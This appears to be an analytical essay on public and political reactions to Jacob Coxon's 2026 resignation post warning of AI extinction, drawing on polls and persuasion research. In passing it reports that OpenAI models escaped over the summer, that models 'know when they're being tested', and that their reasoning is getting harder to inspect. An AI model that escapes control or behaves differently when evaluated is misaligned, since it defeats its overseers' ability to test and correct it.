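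### Believing in extinction without ranking it high

Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI among their top two issues.

So only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes both percentages rough, but people who believed AI will probably end humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue.

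Extinction doesn't rank high among worries about AI either. In April 2026, YouGov found that 18% of Americans were very concerned about it, compared with 63% for misleading deepfakes, 54% for the loss of privacy and 45% for the replacement of jobs. The lowest figure for any of the 15 other harms on its list was 37%, for the reinforcement of society's biases. In September, Quinnipiac found that 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own.

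Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical until voters see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares it with abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade didn't show how much the decision would hurt Republicans. If he is right, the issue's low salience in June is a poor guide to how voters would react to an actual disaster.

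Another possible explanation is that some voters expect extinction only in the distant future, or think politicians can't prevent it. Others may have answered "likely" without giving the matter much thought. SmarterArticles notes that in the Yahoo poll, where most people thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The question allowed only two issues, and someone who worries about AI may still put the cost of living and health care first, so The Argument's headline goes too far in saying these voters "don't care".

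In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the September news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But people can follow the news without ranking AI above other issues, and nobody seems to have repeated The Argument's question in the autumn to see whether AI had become a higher priority.

### Support for slowing down

Most Americans wanted slower or safer development after the post, but the figure again depends on the choices pollsters gave them. When Politico asked whether to pause the development of more advanced models or carry on, people preferred the pause by 48% to 31%. Trump voters were almost evenly divided, 44% for a pause and 40% against, while voters on the left favoured it by 58% to 28%. Reuters and Ipsos asked only whether slowing down would be good or bad, and 55% said good and 13% bad.

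When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether. Many people choose a milder option than a stop when a poll includes one, so their support for "slowing down" doesn't show that they support a pause, let alone a permanent ban.

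Answers also change when a question mentions competition. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought safety was more important than staying at the forefront of innovation. But most people in the CBS poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Many people presumably want both, and politicians on either side can cite a poll that supports them.

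Support for a pause was similar abroad. Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Across these countries and the United States, between 45% and 51% favoured a pause, and between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). These polls had no earlier round either, so they can't show that the warnings increased support for a pause. At least in the United States, support for regulation was already broad in April, when 75% of YouGov's respondents said that AI should be more regulated.

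### What else could have changed opinion

Even a clear rise between August and late September wouldn't show that Coxon's post caused it. OpenAI's models had escaped over the summer, and people were still learning about that. Campaigns for the November midterm elections had drawn attention to data centres. Both could have increased worry about AI even if Coxon had never resigned.

Many events followed the post within days, including Evan Hubinger's estimate and Dario Amodei's essay. On 15 September, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a meeting in Washington. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for the country to "pump the brakes". Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed a slowdown in her annual speech to the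 European Parliament.

Other events could have pushed opinion the other way, at least among Republicans. Trump repeatedly dismissed the warnings and on 14 September called the risk of extinction a hoax. Public First interviewed people both before and after that remark, so its results mix the two. On 19 September, during the Reuters/Ipsos poll, Trump announced plans for an "AI Force". If the post frightened some people while Trump reassured others, the national average could have stayed the same even though many people changed their minds.

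Some of these events were partly consequences of the post. Hubinger was replying to it, and Amodei might not have published his essay that week without it. Someone deciding whether to publish a warning would want to count the effects of responses like these, but someone studying whether reading a post changes beliefs would want to exclude them.

When pollsters ask people whether the warnings affected them, the answers are hard to interpret. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a British poll by Opinium later that month, in which almost one in four said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. Among people aged 18 to 34, about a third said so. But people often misjudge why they changed a habit, and a question that mentions the warnings suggests a reason to them. Records of their AI use before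 and after 8 September would be better evidence.

A poll already under way on 8 September could separate the post's effect from the effects of most of these other events. Researchers could compare people who answered on the 7th with those who answered on the 9th, which was still before Amodei's essay and Trump's remarks. They would have to check that the two groups were otherwise alike, since people who answer a survey at once may differ from those who put it off. They would also need thousands of answers on each day to detect a change of a few percentage points.

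## What makes a person who warns about AI believable?

Most people who read Jacob Coxon's post couldn't check what he wrote about AI, so they had to judge his credibility instead. Psychologists divide source credibility into expertise, which is how well placed the speaker is to know the truth, and trustworthiness, which is how likely the speaker is to tell it. A speaker can have one without the other. For example, a car dealer may know everything about a car and still mislead the buyer.

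### The same words from different people

The classic experiment put different names on identical articles. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students a booklet of four articles, each ending with the name of its supposed author or publisher. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practical nuclear-powered submarine. Some students saw it attributed to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and others to Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for Pravda.

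Right after the reading, Hovland and Weiss counted how many opinions had moved towards an article's position and subtracted those that had moved away. The net shift was 23.0% of cases for credible sources and 6.6% for the others. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84% and 82% of quiz questions correctly, so they had understood the articles they rejected. On submarines, the net shift was 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for Pravda. But on the future of cinemas, a film-gossip columnist did slightly better than Fortune magazine. The main analysis used only 61 students, so the results for single topics are rough.

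Later research has confirmed the effect but suggests it is moderate. A meta-analysis described in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* found that source credibility immediately shifted attitudes by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 65th. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* pools 18 experiments with 14,188 participants and finds that credibility cues made posts seem more credible by about 0.31 standard deviations. Information about the source mattered more than signs of other users' approval. If this applies to warnings about AI, Coxon's past work at Anthropic probably added more to his credibility than his 790,000 likes did.

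How much people rely on the speaker depends on how much they care about the subject. In an experiment in Chaiken's *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), students read either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable person. Those who expected to discuss the topic later found six arguments more persuasive than two, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. Students who expected to discuss a different topic were swayed by likability rather than the number of arguments. Likability isn't the same as credibility, but someone scrolling past a warning on X is probably more like the second group, and someone who listens to an hour-long interview with its author more like the first.

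### When people forget who said it

Hovland and Weiss gave the students the same questions again four weeks later. The net shift had fallen from 23.0% to 12.3% for the credible sources and risen from 6.6% to 14.0% for the others, so the advantage of a credible source had disappeared. The sleeper effect is a delayed rise in the persuasiveness of a message that people at first discounted. Researchers first noticed it during the Second World War, when an army film changed soldiers' opinions more nine weeks after they saw it than five days after.

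More than half of the students could still name the untrustworthy source after four weeks, so the effect probably isn't just people remembering the message and forgetting who said it. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people still know who made the claim but no longer think of that person when the subject comes up.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the effect, and by the 1970s some reviewers thought it wasn't worth studying further. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available experiments and found that it does occur, but only when the arguments are strong and the reason for doubting the source is strong enough to reduce the message's initial impact. The effect is larger when people think carefully about the message and learn only afterwards why they should doubt its source.

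People who read Coxon's thread, found it convincing and then saw a claim that it was a stunt met these conditions, while those who first heard of the thread from a person mocking it did not. However, Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when a speaker and a claim are so closely connected that people can't think of one without the other. Much of the September coverage was about Coxon himself, so each mention of the story probably reminded people who distrusted him why they did.

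A weak argument from a credible speaker can also become more persuasive over time. Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento (2017) found this effect in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, and attributed it to people paying attention to the source instead of the arguments. A reader might forget that Coxon gave few details and remember only that a researcher at a leading AI company was frightened.

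### Speaking against one's own interest

People discount a claim when the speaker would gain from being believed, and give it extra weight when the speaker would lose. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams demonstrated this in 1966 with statements about the courts from a convicted criminal and a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, which would have been bad for him. His character and knowledge of the law were the same in both cases, but readers couldn't explain the second argument by his self-interest.

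Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) divided the reasons for discounting a speaker into two kinds. A speaker with a reporting bias knows the truth but has a reason not to tell it, as a politician might in front of a hostile audience. A speaker with a knowledge bias is honest but has a one-sided view of the facts because of their background or the people they spend time with. In their experiment, students read a speech attacking a company for polluting a river. The students found it more persuasive when the speaker had a business background or was addressing a business audience, because neither bias could then explain what he said.

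Critics have accused Coxon and his colleagues of both biases. Those who call the warnings a marketing stunt allege a reporting bias, while Nathan Lambert, who thinks that people inside the labs have lost touch, alleges a knowledge bias. Giving up money is good evidence against a reporting bias but not against a knowledge bias, since people who live among others with the same fears can be sincere and still be wrong.

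A speaker's expertise makes their bias matter more. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to value used cars using estimates from advisers who had examined them. The advisers differed in how much they knew about cars, and some were friends of the buyer or the seller. The results fitted a model in which people first correct an estimate for the adviser's bias and then weight it mainly by the adviser's expertise.

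Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guide price for a car is $10,000 and an adviser says it is worth $12,000. If the adviser is the seller's friend, a listener might adjust his estimate down to $11,000. If he is the buyer's friend, who had a reason to name a low price, the listener might adjust it up to $13,000. A listener who gives an expert's adjusted estimate a weight of 80% and the guide price 20% would value the car at $10,800 or $12,400, depending on whose friend the expert is. If the adviser is a novice whose adjusted estimate gets a weight of only 30%, the valuations are $10,300 and $10,900. The adviser's loyalties therefore change the valuation by $1,600 if he is an expert and by $600 if he is a novice. By the same logic, a conflict of interest should damage a warning from the head of an AI company more than one from an amateur.

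### How a cost makes words believable

Speakers can also show that they mean what they say by doing something that would make little sense if they didn't. Someone who says that a wild mushroom is safe is more convincing after eating one. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2009) calls such acts credibility-enhancing displays. He argues that humans evolved to look for them because language makes it easy to deceive people, and that these displays help explain why religions with demanding rituals and martyrs spread. The display doesn't have to be painful for a sincere person. Someone who believes the mushroom is safe can eat it without fear, but a liar would be risking his life.

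In other words, a costly signal works only if the act is worth its cost to a sincere person but not to an insincere one. For a resignation, call the money the person gives up E, the personal benefit of the attention B, and the value a sincere person places on warning others V. An insincere person resigns only if B is greater than E, while a sincere one resigns if B + V is greater than E. The resignation therefore separates the two when

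B < E < B + V

Suppose a person who resigns gives up shares worth $1 million. If the fame from resigning is worth $300,000 to them, an impostor would lose $700,000, so only someone who cares about the warning would resign. If the fame is worth $2 million, an impostor would resign too, and we can't infer sincerity from the resignation. A large sacrifice is therefore weak evidence of sincerity if the reward for making it is larger.

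### The insider who quits

Anthropic employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares. Coxon left after four. He could have waited two more months, collected his first shares and published the same thread in November. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios contrasts him with other AI researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and had presumably kept their shares.

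He still holds equity in OpenAI, however. This makes leaving easier, because someone who already owns valuable shares can better afford to give up others. It also gives him a financial interest in the industry he criticised. He gains if talk of extinction makes AI companies look more powerful and so more valuable, and he might also gain if his post damaged one of OpenAI's main competitors. But he attacked OpenAI too, and the temporary ban on improving models that he raised as a possibility would probably lower the value of his shares. His remaining equity is a reason for some caution, but it seems an unlikely motive for what he wrote.

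Coxon's potential gain is less certain. National media were soon interviewing him, and he was considering a career as an independent commentator, so the attention may have been worth a lot to him. The calculation depends, though, on what he could have expected when he resigned. He knew that the Wall Street Journal would publish his story, but earlier resignation posts had drawn a few million views at most, so he could hardly have planned on 169 million. Axios doesn't report the value of the unvested shares, so outsiders can't weigh them against what he stood to gain.

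An example with invented numbers shows how far such a sacrifice should move an observer. Of 1,000 AI researchers who say in public that AI could kill everyone, suppose that 500 mean it and 500 don't. Among the sincere ones, 8% quit before their shares vest, which makes 40 people. Among the others, 2% do so for some other reason, which makes 10. Quitting early is then four times likelier from a sincere person, and 40 of the 50 who quit early, or 80%, are sincere. The same calculation in odds is

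1:1 × 4 = 4:1

A more suspicious observer who first thought that only one in five was sincere would move from odds of 1:4 to even odds. The resignation is equally strong evidence for both observers, but they still disagree because they started with different odds.

Neither of them can learn anything further from this calculation about whether AI will kill everyone, because the factor of four compares sincere people with insincere ones. For that, they would need to know how much likelier researchers are to quit in fear if the danger is real than if it isn't. If researchers would become equally frightened either way, perhaps because they all read the same arguments and talk to the same worried colleagues, that ratio is 1. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 10% should then stay at 10%, even if they are certain that Coxon meant every word. If real danger made such resignations twice as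 likely, the estimate would rise to 18% (odds of 1:9 become 2:9). The vesting example doesn't show which ratio is right.

The second factor may well be close to 1, because large companies will have some frightened employees in any case. If each of 3,000 researchers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning out of worry in a given year, the chance of at least one such resignation that year would be 95%. Someone who already knows that many AI researchers are afraid learns little more about the danger when one of them acts on that fear.

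### Four months at Anthropic and no documents

Reporters' main complaint about Coxon was that he offered no proof. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, credited him for forfeiting his shares but called the post vague. She wanted screenshots, emails, and examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, so that regulators would have something to act on. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that this would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not really a whistleblower, because he had revealed no non-public information about what the companies were doing.

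His short time at Anthropic makes this worse, because four months gave him little time to learn how the company makes decisions or see how it behaves when safety and speed conflict. He had spent much longer at OpenAI, but he worked on pretraining at both companies. That made him an expert in building powerful models, which is related to but different from the question of whether anyone can control them.

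How much this matters depends on which of his claims one is judging. Neither four months nor ten years at Anthropic would be enough to establish that AI will probably kill everyone. Documents would help a great deal to show that Anthropic behaves irresponsibly, but he accused it of no particular lapse. His best-known claim was about what AI developers believe, and a new employee can learn what colleagues say about that within a few weeks. Screenshots of private conversations would have been one kind of proof, but those colleagues could also confirm the claim themselves.

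Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton did so, and they knew firsthand what people at Anthropic believed. Hubinger and Marks still worked there, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had an obvious reason to keep quiet. Forlini thought the lack of detail in Coxon's post might even have helped, by making it easier for other researchers to speak up without having to prove anything.

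The confirmation was only partial. According to NDTV, Hubinger added that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. A few endorsements can show that some senior people hold a belief, but not how common it is. Colleagues who thought Coxon was exaggerating had less reason to post about it, and if they had, they might have looked as if they were defending their employer. An anonymous survey of everyone at the company would be more informative.

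Coxon did offer one observation from his own work, telling Axios that models "know when they're being tested" and that this had become an ordinary part of working with them. AI companies had published similar findings before, but this was a specific claim about the technology that other researchers could check. Such claims are more direct evidence about the danger than anything he gave up.

### The executive

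When the head of an AI company says that AI could kill everyone, people often reply that the warning is advertising. They argue that it attracts investors and customers by making the product sound powerful, makes the company look responsible, and draws attention away from more ordinary problems, such as mistakes and high costs. On this view, executives risk little by talking about extinction, because nobody expects them to stop selling the product.

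The usual argument against dismissing these warnings as advertising is that few industries tell the public their products could kill customers. A government that believes such a warning may also impose inspections, delays or bans, and Coxon's post soon prompted demands for such measures in Washington. Some people in the industry have asked for intervention outright. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for state action and a coordinated slowdown, and warned that the "thought" processes of advanced models were becoming harder to examine.

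Sceptics respond that regulation can benefit a company if it hurts competitors more. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump accuse "doomers" of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Anthropic answers that governing AI properly means more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. A rule that a rich company can easily afford may ruin a small one, so support for regulation in general is weak evidence of sincerity, much weaker than support for a rule that would cost the speaker's own company more than its rivals.

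Executives' private statements would be a better test. If talk of extinction were mainly marketing, we would expect them to sound more frightened in public than among colleagues. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers instead tone down their fears for the press. His colleagues' replies are consistent with this, though Hubinger and Marks were mostly describing researchers, who don't have to sell anything. A company's internal messages could settle the question for particular people if a court or congressional committee ever obtained them.

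Executives may benefit from warning about AI, as the marketing objection claims, and still mean what they say. If an executive would give the same warning whether or not he believed it, the warning isn't evidence of his sincerity either way, and listeners should keep whatever opinion of him they had before. Acts that could hurt the company are better evidence. Any company could make the promise Mint quotes from Anthropic, to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Dario Amodei's commitment to give independent evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems is harder to fake, because evaluators might find something embarrassing and publish it.

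Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides some direct evidence of how the public reacts to executives' warnings. It describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions to messages about AI. In the first round, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei had all warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard of. Participants who had previously seemed to regard catastrophic risk as fearmongering now took it more seriously, and many were horrified.

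This suggests that an event can persuade people whom an authority can't. But these were focus groups, not a randomised experiment, and Engagious was looking for messages that would build support for safety rules. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. The new version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed some sceptics by itself.

People who dismiss a warning about AI as advertising may not dismiss it for long. *Source memory for advertisements* describes an experiment in which participants found statements about products less credible when they were labeled as coming from an advertisement rather than a trustworthy tester. The label mattered much less when participants rated the statements again later. This isn't quite a sleeper effect, in which a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time, because ratings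 fell on average. The tester's statements must therefore have lost credibility, and the advertisements may not have gained any. So people may become less suspicious that an AI executive's warning is advertising without becoming more worried about extinction.

### The outside scientist or campaigner

Someone who has never worked for an AI company has no shares to protect and no product to sell. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Independent experts came first with 43%, followed by the federal government and international bodies with 20% each, state and local government with 19%, and AI companies in last place with 15%. There is little reason to suspect bias in Anthropic's favour, because the result is unfavourable to AI companies like Anthropic and the polling company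 YouGov did the interviews.

However, the question was about making decisions, and someone can believe what a company admits without wanting it to decide. A tobacco company that said its cigarettes caused cancer would be easy to believe, even for people who would never let it write smoking laws. Low trust in AI companies may even make a former employee who criticises the company more believable, but it should make an executive less believable if the warning sounds like part of a sales pitch.

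People who warn about AI from outside the companies are more independent, but they have no access to unreleased models and can't report what people say inside. They may also have other interests, such as books to sell, donors to please or a reputation that depends on the danger being real. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. A campaigner they fund may not know or care about those investments, but an opponent can still point to the connection.

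It isn't clear which outsiders count as experts, either. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. Someone who trusts AI safety specialists will therefore hear more alarming estimates than someone who trusts AI researchers in general, but this difference alone doesn't show which group has better judgment.

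Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, according to *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025). The difference came mainly from a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. That belief is about the effects of AI scientists' work more than their honesty, so it may not make a scientist who warns of such consequences less believable. Views of AI scientists were also less politicised than views of climate scientists, so a warning from an AI scientist has a better chance of being heard by both parties.

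Only an experiment can show whether the messenger matters when the message is the same, and the closest one about AI found almost no difference between a scientist and a journalist. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short favourable or unfavourable text on AI's environmental effects, from a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The unfavourable text lowered ratings by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a journalist. The favourable text raised them by 20 and 21 points, respectively.

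The content of the text therefore made a difference of about 50 points, compared with at most 2 for the messenger. Among many other outcomes, the messenger clearly affected only how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it, and with so many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance. But the contrast between messengers was much weaker than that between Oppenheimer and Pravda, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority, and neither messenger stood to gain or lose anything. Researchers can also measure the energy use of data centres. The messenger could matter more for warnings of extinction, where readers have much less to go on besides the speaker.

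## Does it matter who reposts the warning?

Some people saw Jacob Coxon's warning on its own, while others saw it because a senator, a musician or a friend had reposted it. Readers may trust the reposter more or less than the author. A celebrity's repost also reaches more people, so the warning may gain viewers without becoming any more persuasive. To separate the two effects, researchers have to keep the audience the same and change only the reposter's name.

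### Celebrities and vaccines in Indonesia

Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?*, ran an experiment on Twitter in 2015 and 2016. They recruited 37 Indonesian celebrities, including musicians, actors and government officials, and nine organisations. Each let the researchers use their account to send up to 33 tweets promoting vaccination, drawn at random from 550 that the health ministry had approved. The researchers also recruited 1,032 ordinary users, mostly students. A celebrity's account either posted a tweet directly or retweeted it from an ordinary user's account.

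The experiment relied on the fact that a retweet showed only the original tweet's author and the last person to pass it on. If a singer wrote a tweet and her follower Budi retweeted it, his friend Sari would see the singer's name and Budi's. But if a student wrote the tweet, the singer retweeted it and Budi then passed it on, Sari would see only the student's name and Budi's. She would be two steps from the singer either way, but in the second case she wouldn't know the singer was involved.

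People in Sari's position liked or retweeted the messages 72% more when they could see the celebrity's name. But Budi might have been choosier about which students' tweets he passed on, which would have changed who saw them, so the researchers had some participants' accounts retweet messages chosen at random. The effect was about as large, though this sample was too small to rule out chance.

The celebrities' direct followers, who always knew that the celebrity was involved, liked or retweeted a message three times as often when the celebrity had written it as when the celebrity had passed on an ordinary user's tweet. Alatas and colleagues calculate that about two-thirds of the celebrity effect comes from authorship. This figure is doubtful because they treat the 72% as the effect of endorsement alone, although people in Sari's position saw a celebrity's name only when the celebrity was the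 author. The threefold difference doesn't depend on that calculation, and it suggests that famous people help a warning spread more by writing about it in their own words than by reposting it.

Adding a source, such as a link or the health ministry's Twitter handle, reduced retweets by 27%. Alatas and colleagues suggest that people share things partly to show they can recognise good information, which is less impressive when the message cites a source. Reporters criticised Coxon for offering no documents, but the lack of documents may not have slowed the spread of his post.

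*When Celebrities Speak* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, also examined repetition. Followers who saw messages from two celebrities in a day retweeted about twice as much as those who saw one, and those who saw three retweeted 2.6 times as much. Seeing more than three brought no clear further increase. The final version leaves this result out, so the result deserves less weight. If it holds for warnings about AI, the second and third celebrities to appear in someone's feed with the warning matter more than the tenth.

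Celebrities made people much more likely to pass a message on, but had much less effect on what people believed. The researchers randomly chose which celebrities would tweet first, then telephoned 2,441 of their followers before the rest began. Seeing 15 more campaign tweets raised the share who had heard of the campaign's hashtag from about 8% to 9%. The share who knew that the vaccines were made in Indonesia, which mattered because of a rumour that they contained pig products, rose from 58% by about 2.5 percentage points, but this could be due to chance. Knowledge of three other facts did not measurably change. One of these was that vaccines were free, which only 39% had known beforehand, so many people could still have learned it.

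### Trusted and distrusted sharers

The Media Insight Project, a collaboration between two American research organisations, tested credibility more directly in a study published in 2017. It asked 1,489 Americans how much they trusted eight public figures on health, including Oprah Winfrey and the US surgeon general. Each participant then saw a mock Facebook post in which one of these figures shared an article about diabetes. For half the participants, it was someone they had said they trusted, and for the rest, someone they had said they distrusted. Everyone saw the same article, but half saw it attributed to the Associated Press and half to DailyNewsReview.com, an outlet the researchers had made up.

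When a trusted person shared the article, 52% of those who saw it labeled as an Associated Press story thought it got the facts right, as did 49% of those who saw it labeled with an invented source. When a distrusted person shared the Associated Press version, only 32% thought so. People were also more willing to pass the article on when a trusted person shared it (38%) than when a distrusted person did (24%).

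People don't seem to realise how much the sharer influences them. In an earlier survey, 66% of people who got news on Facebook said their trust in the original outlet greatly affected whether they trusted a story, while 48% said the same of their trust in the person who posted it. In the experiment, about half remembered who had shared the article, but only about two in ten remembered the outlet.

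Sterrett, Malato and colleagues (2018), in *Who Shared It?*, combined five questions about the article into a score from 1 to 5. The score was about 0.3 points higher, or a little under 0.4 standard deviations, when people trusted the sharer than when they distrusted the sharer. Replacing the invented outlet with the Associated Press raised it by 0.1 points at most. These effects aren't directly comparable, because the study compared trusted sharers with distrusted ones, but a trusted outlet with an unknown one. Among people who saw the Associated Press label, 47% of those who trusted the agency thought the article got the facts right, compared with 34% of those who didn't. An outlet that people actively distrust may therefore lower the score nearly as much as a distrusted sharer. Everyone saw a sharer, so we also can't tell whether a trusted one raises the score or a distrusted one lowers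 it.

Most people had never heard of Coxon, so he was a little like the invented outlet. People probably took his post more seriously when someone they trusted reposted it than when someone they disliked did. But the researchers deliberately chose an article that wasn't political, and people may judge a claim about human extinction differently.

### Following a party

An elite cue is a politician's or other prominent person's position that followers use to guide their own. The political scientist John Zaller set out the best-known version of elite cue theory in 1992. People rarely have time to study political questions, so they rely on leaders whose values they share. Extinction from AI is a complex issue that people know little about. Cues tend to work best on such issues, according to a review of the research in *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025).

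Geoffrey Cohen (2003) showed liberal and conservative students either a generous or a strict welfare policy. When he told them which party supported it, they mostly backed their own party's policy, even if its content went against their usual views. They also denied that the party had influenced them. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) ran a similar test with Donald Trump, who had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues. Telling Republicans that he held the liberal position made them more liberal, and telling them he held the conservative one made them more conservative.

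Party endorsements seem to matter more when the parties are far apart. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) gave people strong and weak arguments about oil drilling and immigration. People who were told that the parties were deeply divided relied more on their party's endorsement and less on the quality of the arguments, and they were more confident in the opinions they formed this way.

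Other experiments suggest that people don't follow their leaders so blindly. John Bullock (2011) found that when people received a reasonable amount of information about a policy, it affected their views at least as much as party cues did. In many experiments, participants learn little about a policy except which party supports it, and this may exaggerate the effect of the cue.

Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) compared the effects of persuasive messages and party leaders' positions on 24 policy issues, with about 4,500 participants. Some people read a persuasive message, some learned that their own party's leader disagreed with it, and some got both. The leader's position often had a larger effect than the message, but the message still persuaded people. If AI is similar, a Republican who reads Coxon's post and then hears Trump dismiss it may end up no more worried than before,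 so a poll would show no effect even though the post did persuade them.

Stephen Nicholson (2012) found that endorsements from the other party's leader turned people against a policy, while endorsements from their own leader did little to win them over. By this reasoning, a repost from Bernie Sanders might do more to turn Republicans against a warning than to persuade Democrats.

### Experiments on AI

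Nobody seems to have published an experiment that attaches party names to a warning of extinction. The closest large study, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about what AI and automation would do to the economy. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted government intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

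The statements brought opinions closer together, because the pessimistic one had more effect on people who started out positive about the technology, and the optimistic one on people who started out negative. They didn't make people more willing to act, and the optimistic and balanced ones made them about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Politicians can apparently talk about AI without dividing people, at least when nobody knows their party, but in September 2026 everybody knew which parties the politicians belonged to.

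*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested whether people are harder to persuade when they think a source is biased against their party. ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting participants' misconceptions about economic policy when the researchers had first told them that it was biased in this way. This held whether or not the misconception matched the party's position, so participants had become more suspicious of the source and weren't just defending their party's position. The same could happen to a warning about AI if Republicans come to see it as a Democratic cause.

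### Who took up Coxon's warning

The prominent people who responded to Coxon came from different political camps. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) quotes Ted Cruz, who said on *The View* that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". Cruz recalled Elon Musk once telling him that the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10–20%. Sanders cited a poll in support of banning superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called the post "exhibit number 739" in the case for a bill he wanted Congress to pass. The musician Sheryl Crow wrote on Instagram that AI has the capacity to "eliminate us in order to continue". Responses also came from the investor Bill Ackman, who endorsed Trump in 2024, and Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic nomination in 2020 and later founded a third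 party.

Many of them used their own words, which the Indonesian experiment suggests spreads a message more effectively. Crow and Cruz also reached people who don't use X. But a musician's endorsement gives her fans no new evidence about AI, and Sanders and Lieu used the warning to support things they already wanted. Cruz's reaction was more surprising, since he had backed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) found that Republican politicians were the most effective at correcting misinformation about climate change, presumably because people didn't expect it from them. Cruz may have been persuasive for the same reason, although *The View* is a talk show with mostly liberal hosts and probably isn't where most Republicans get their political cues.

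Trump soon called the risk a hoax, which gave Republicans who wanted to dismiss the warning a reason to do so. His adviser David Sacks argued on a podcast that Coxon had disclosed nothing new, according to amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter that agrees with him. Two days after the post, the conservative site Townhall published a sceptical article, *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), and tagged it "Bernie Sanders", "Democrat Party" and "AI fearmongering".

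### When both parties speak, and when one owns the issue

Zaller's theory predicts that people who follow politics will shift their opinions in the same direction when leaders of both parties agree, and split by party when the leaders disagree. A party owns an issue when voters associate the issue with that party and trust that party more to handle it. If Democrats came to own extinction risk, Republicans might reject the warning because of who was giving it.

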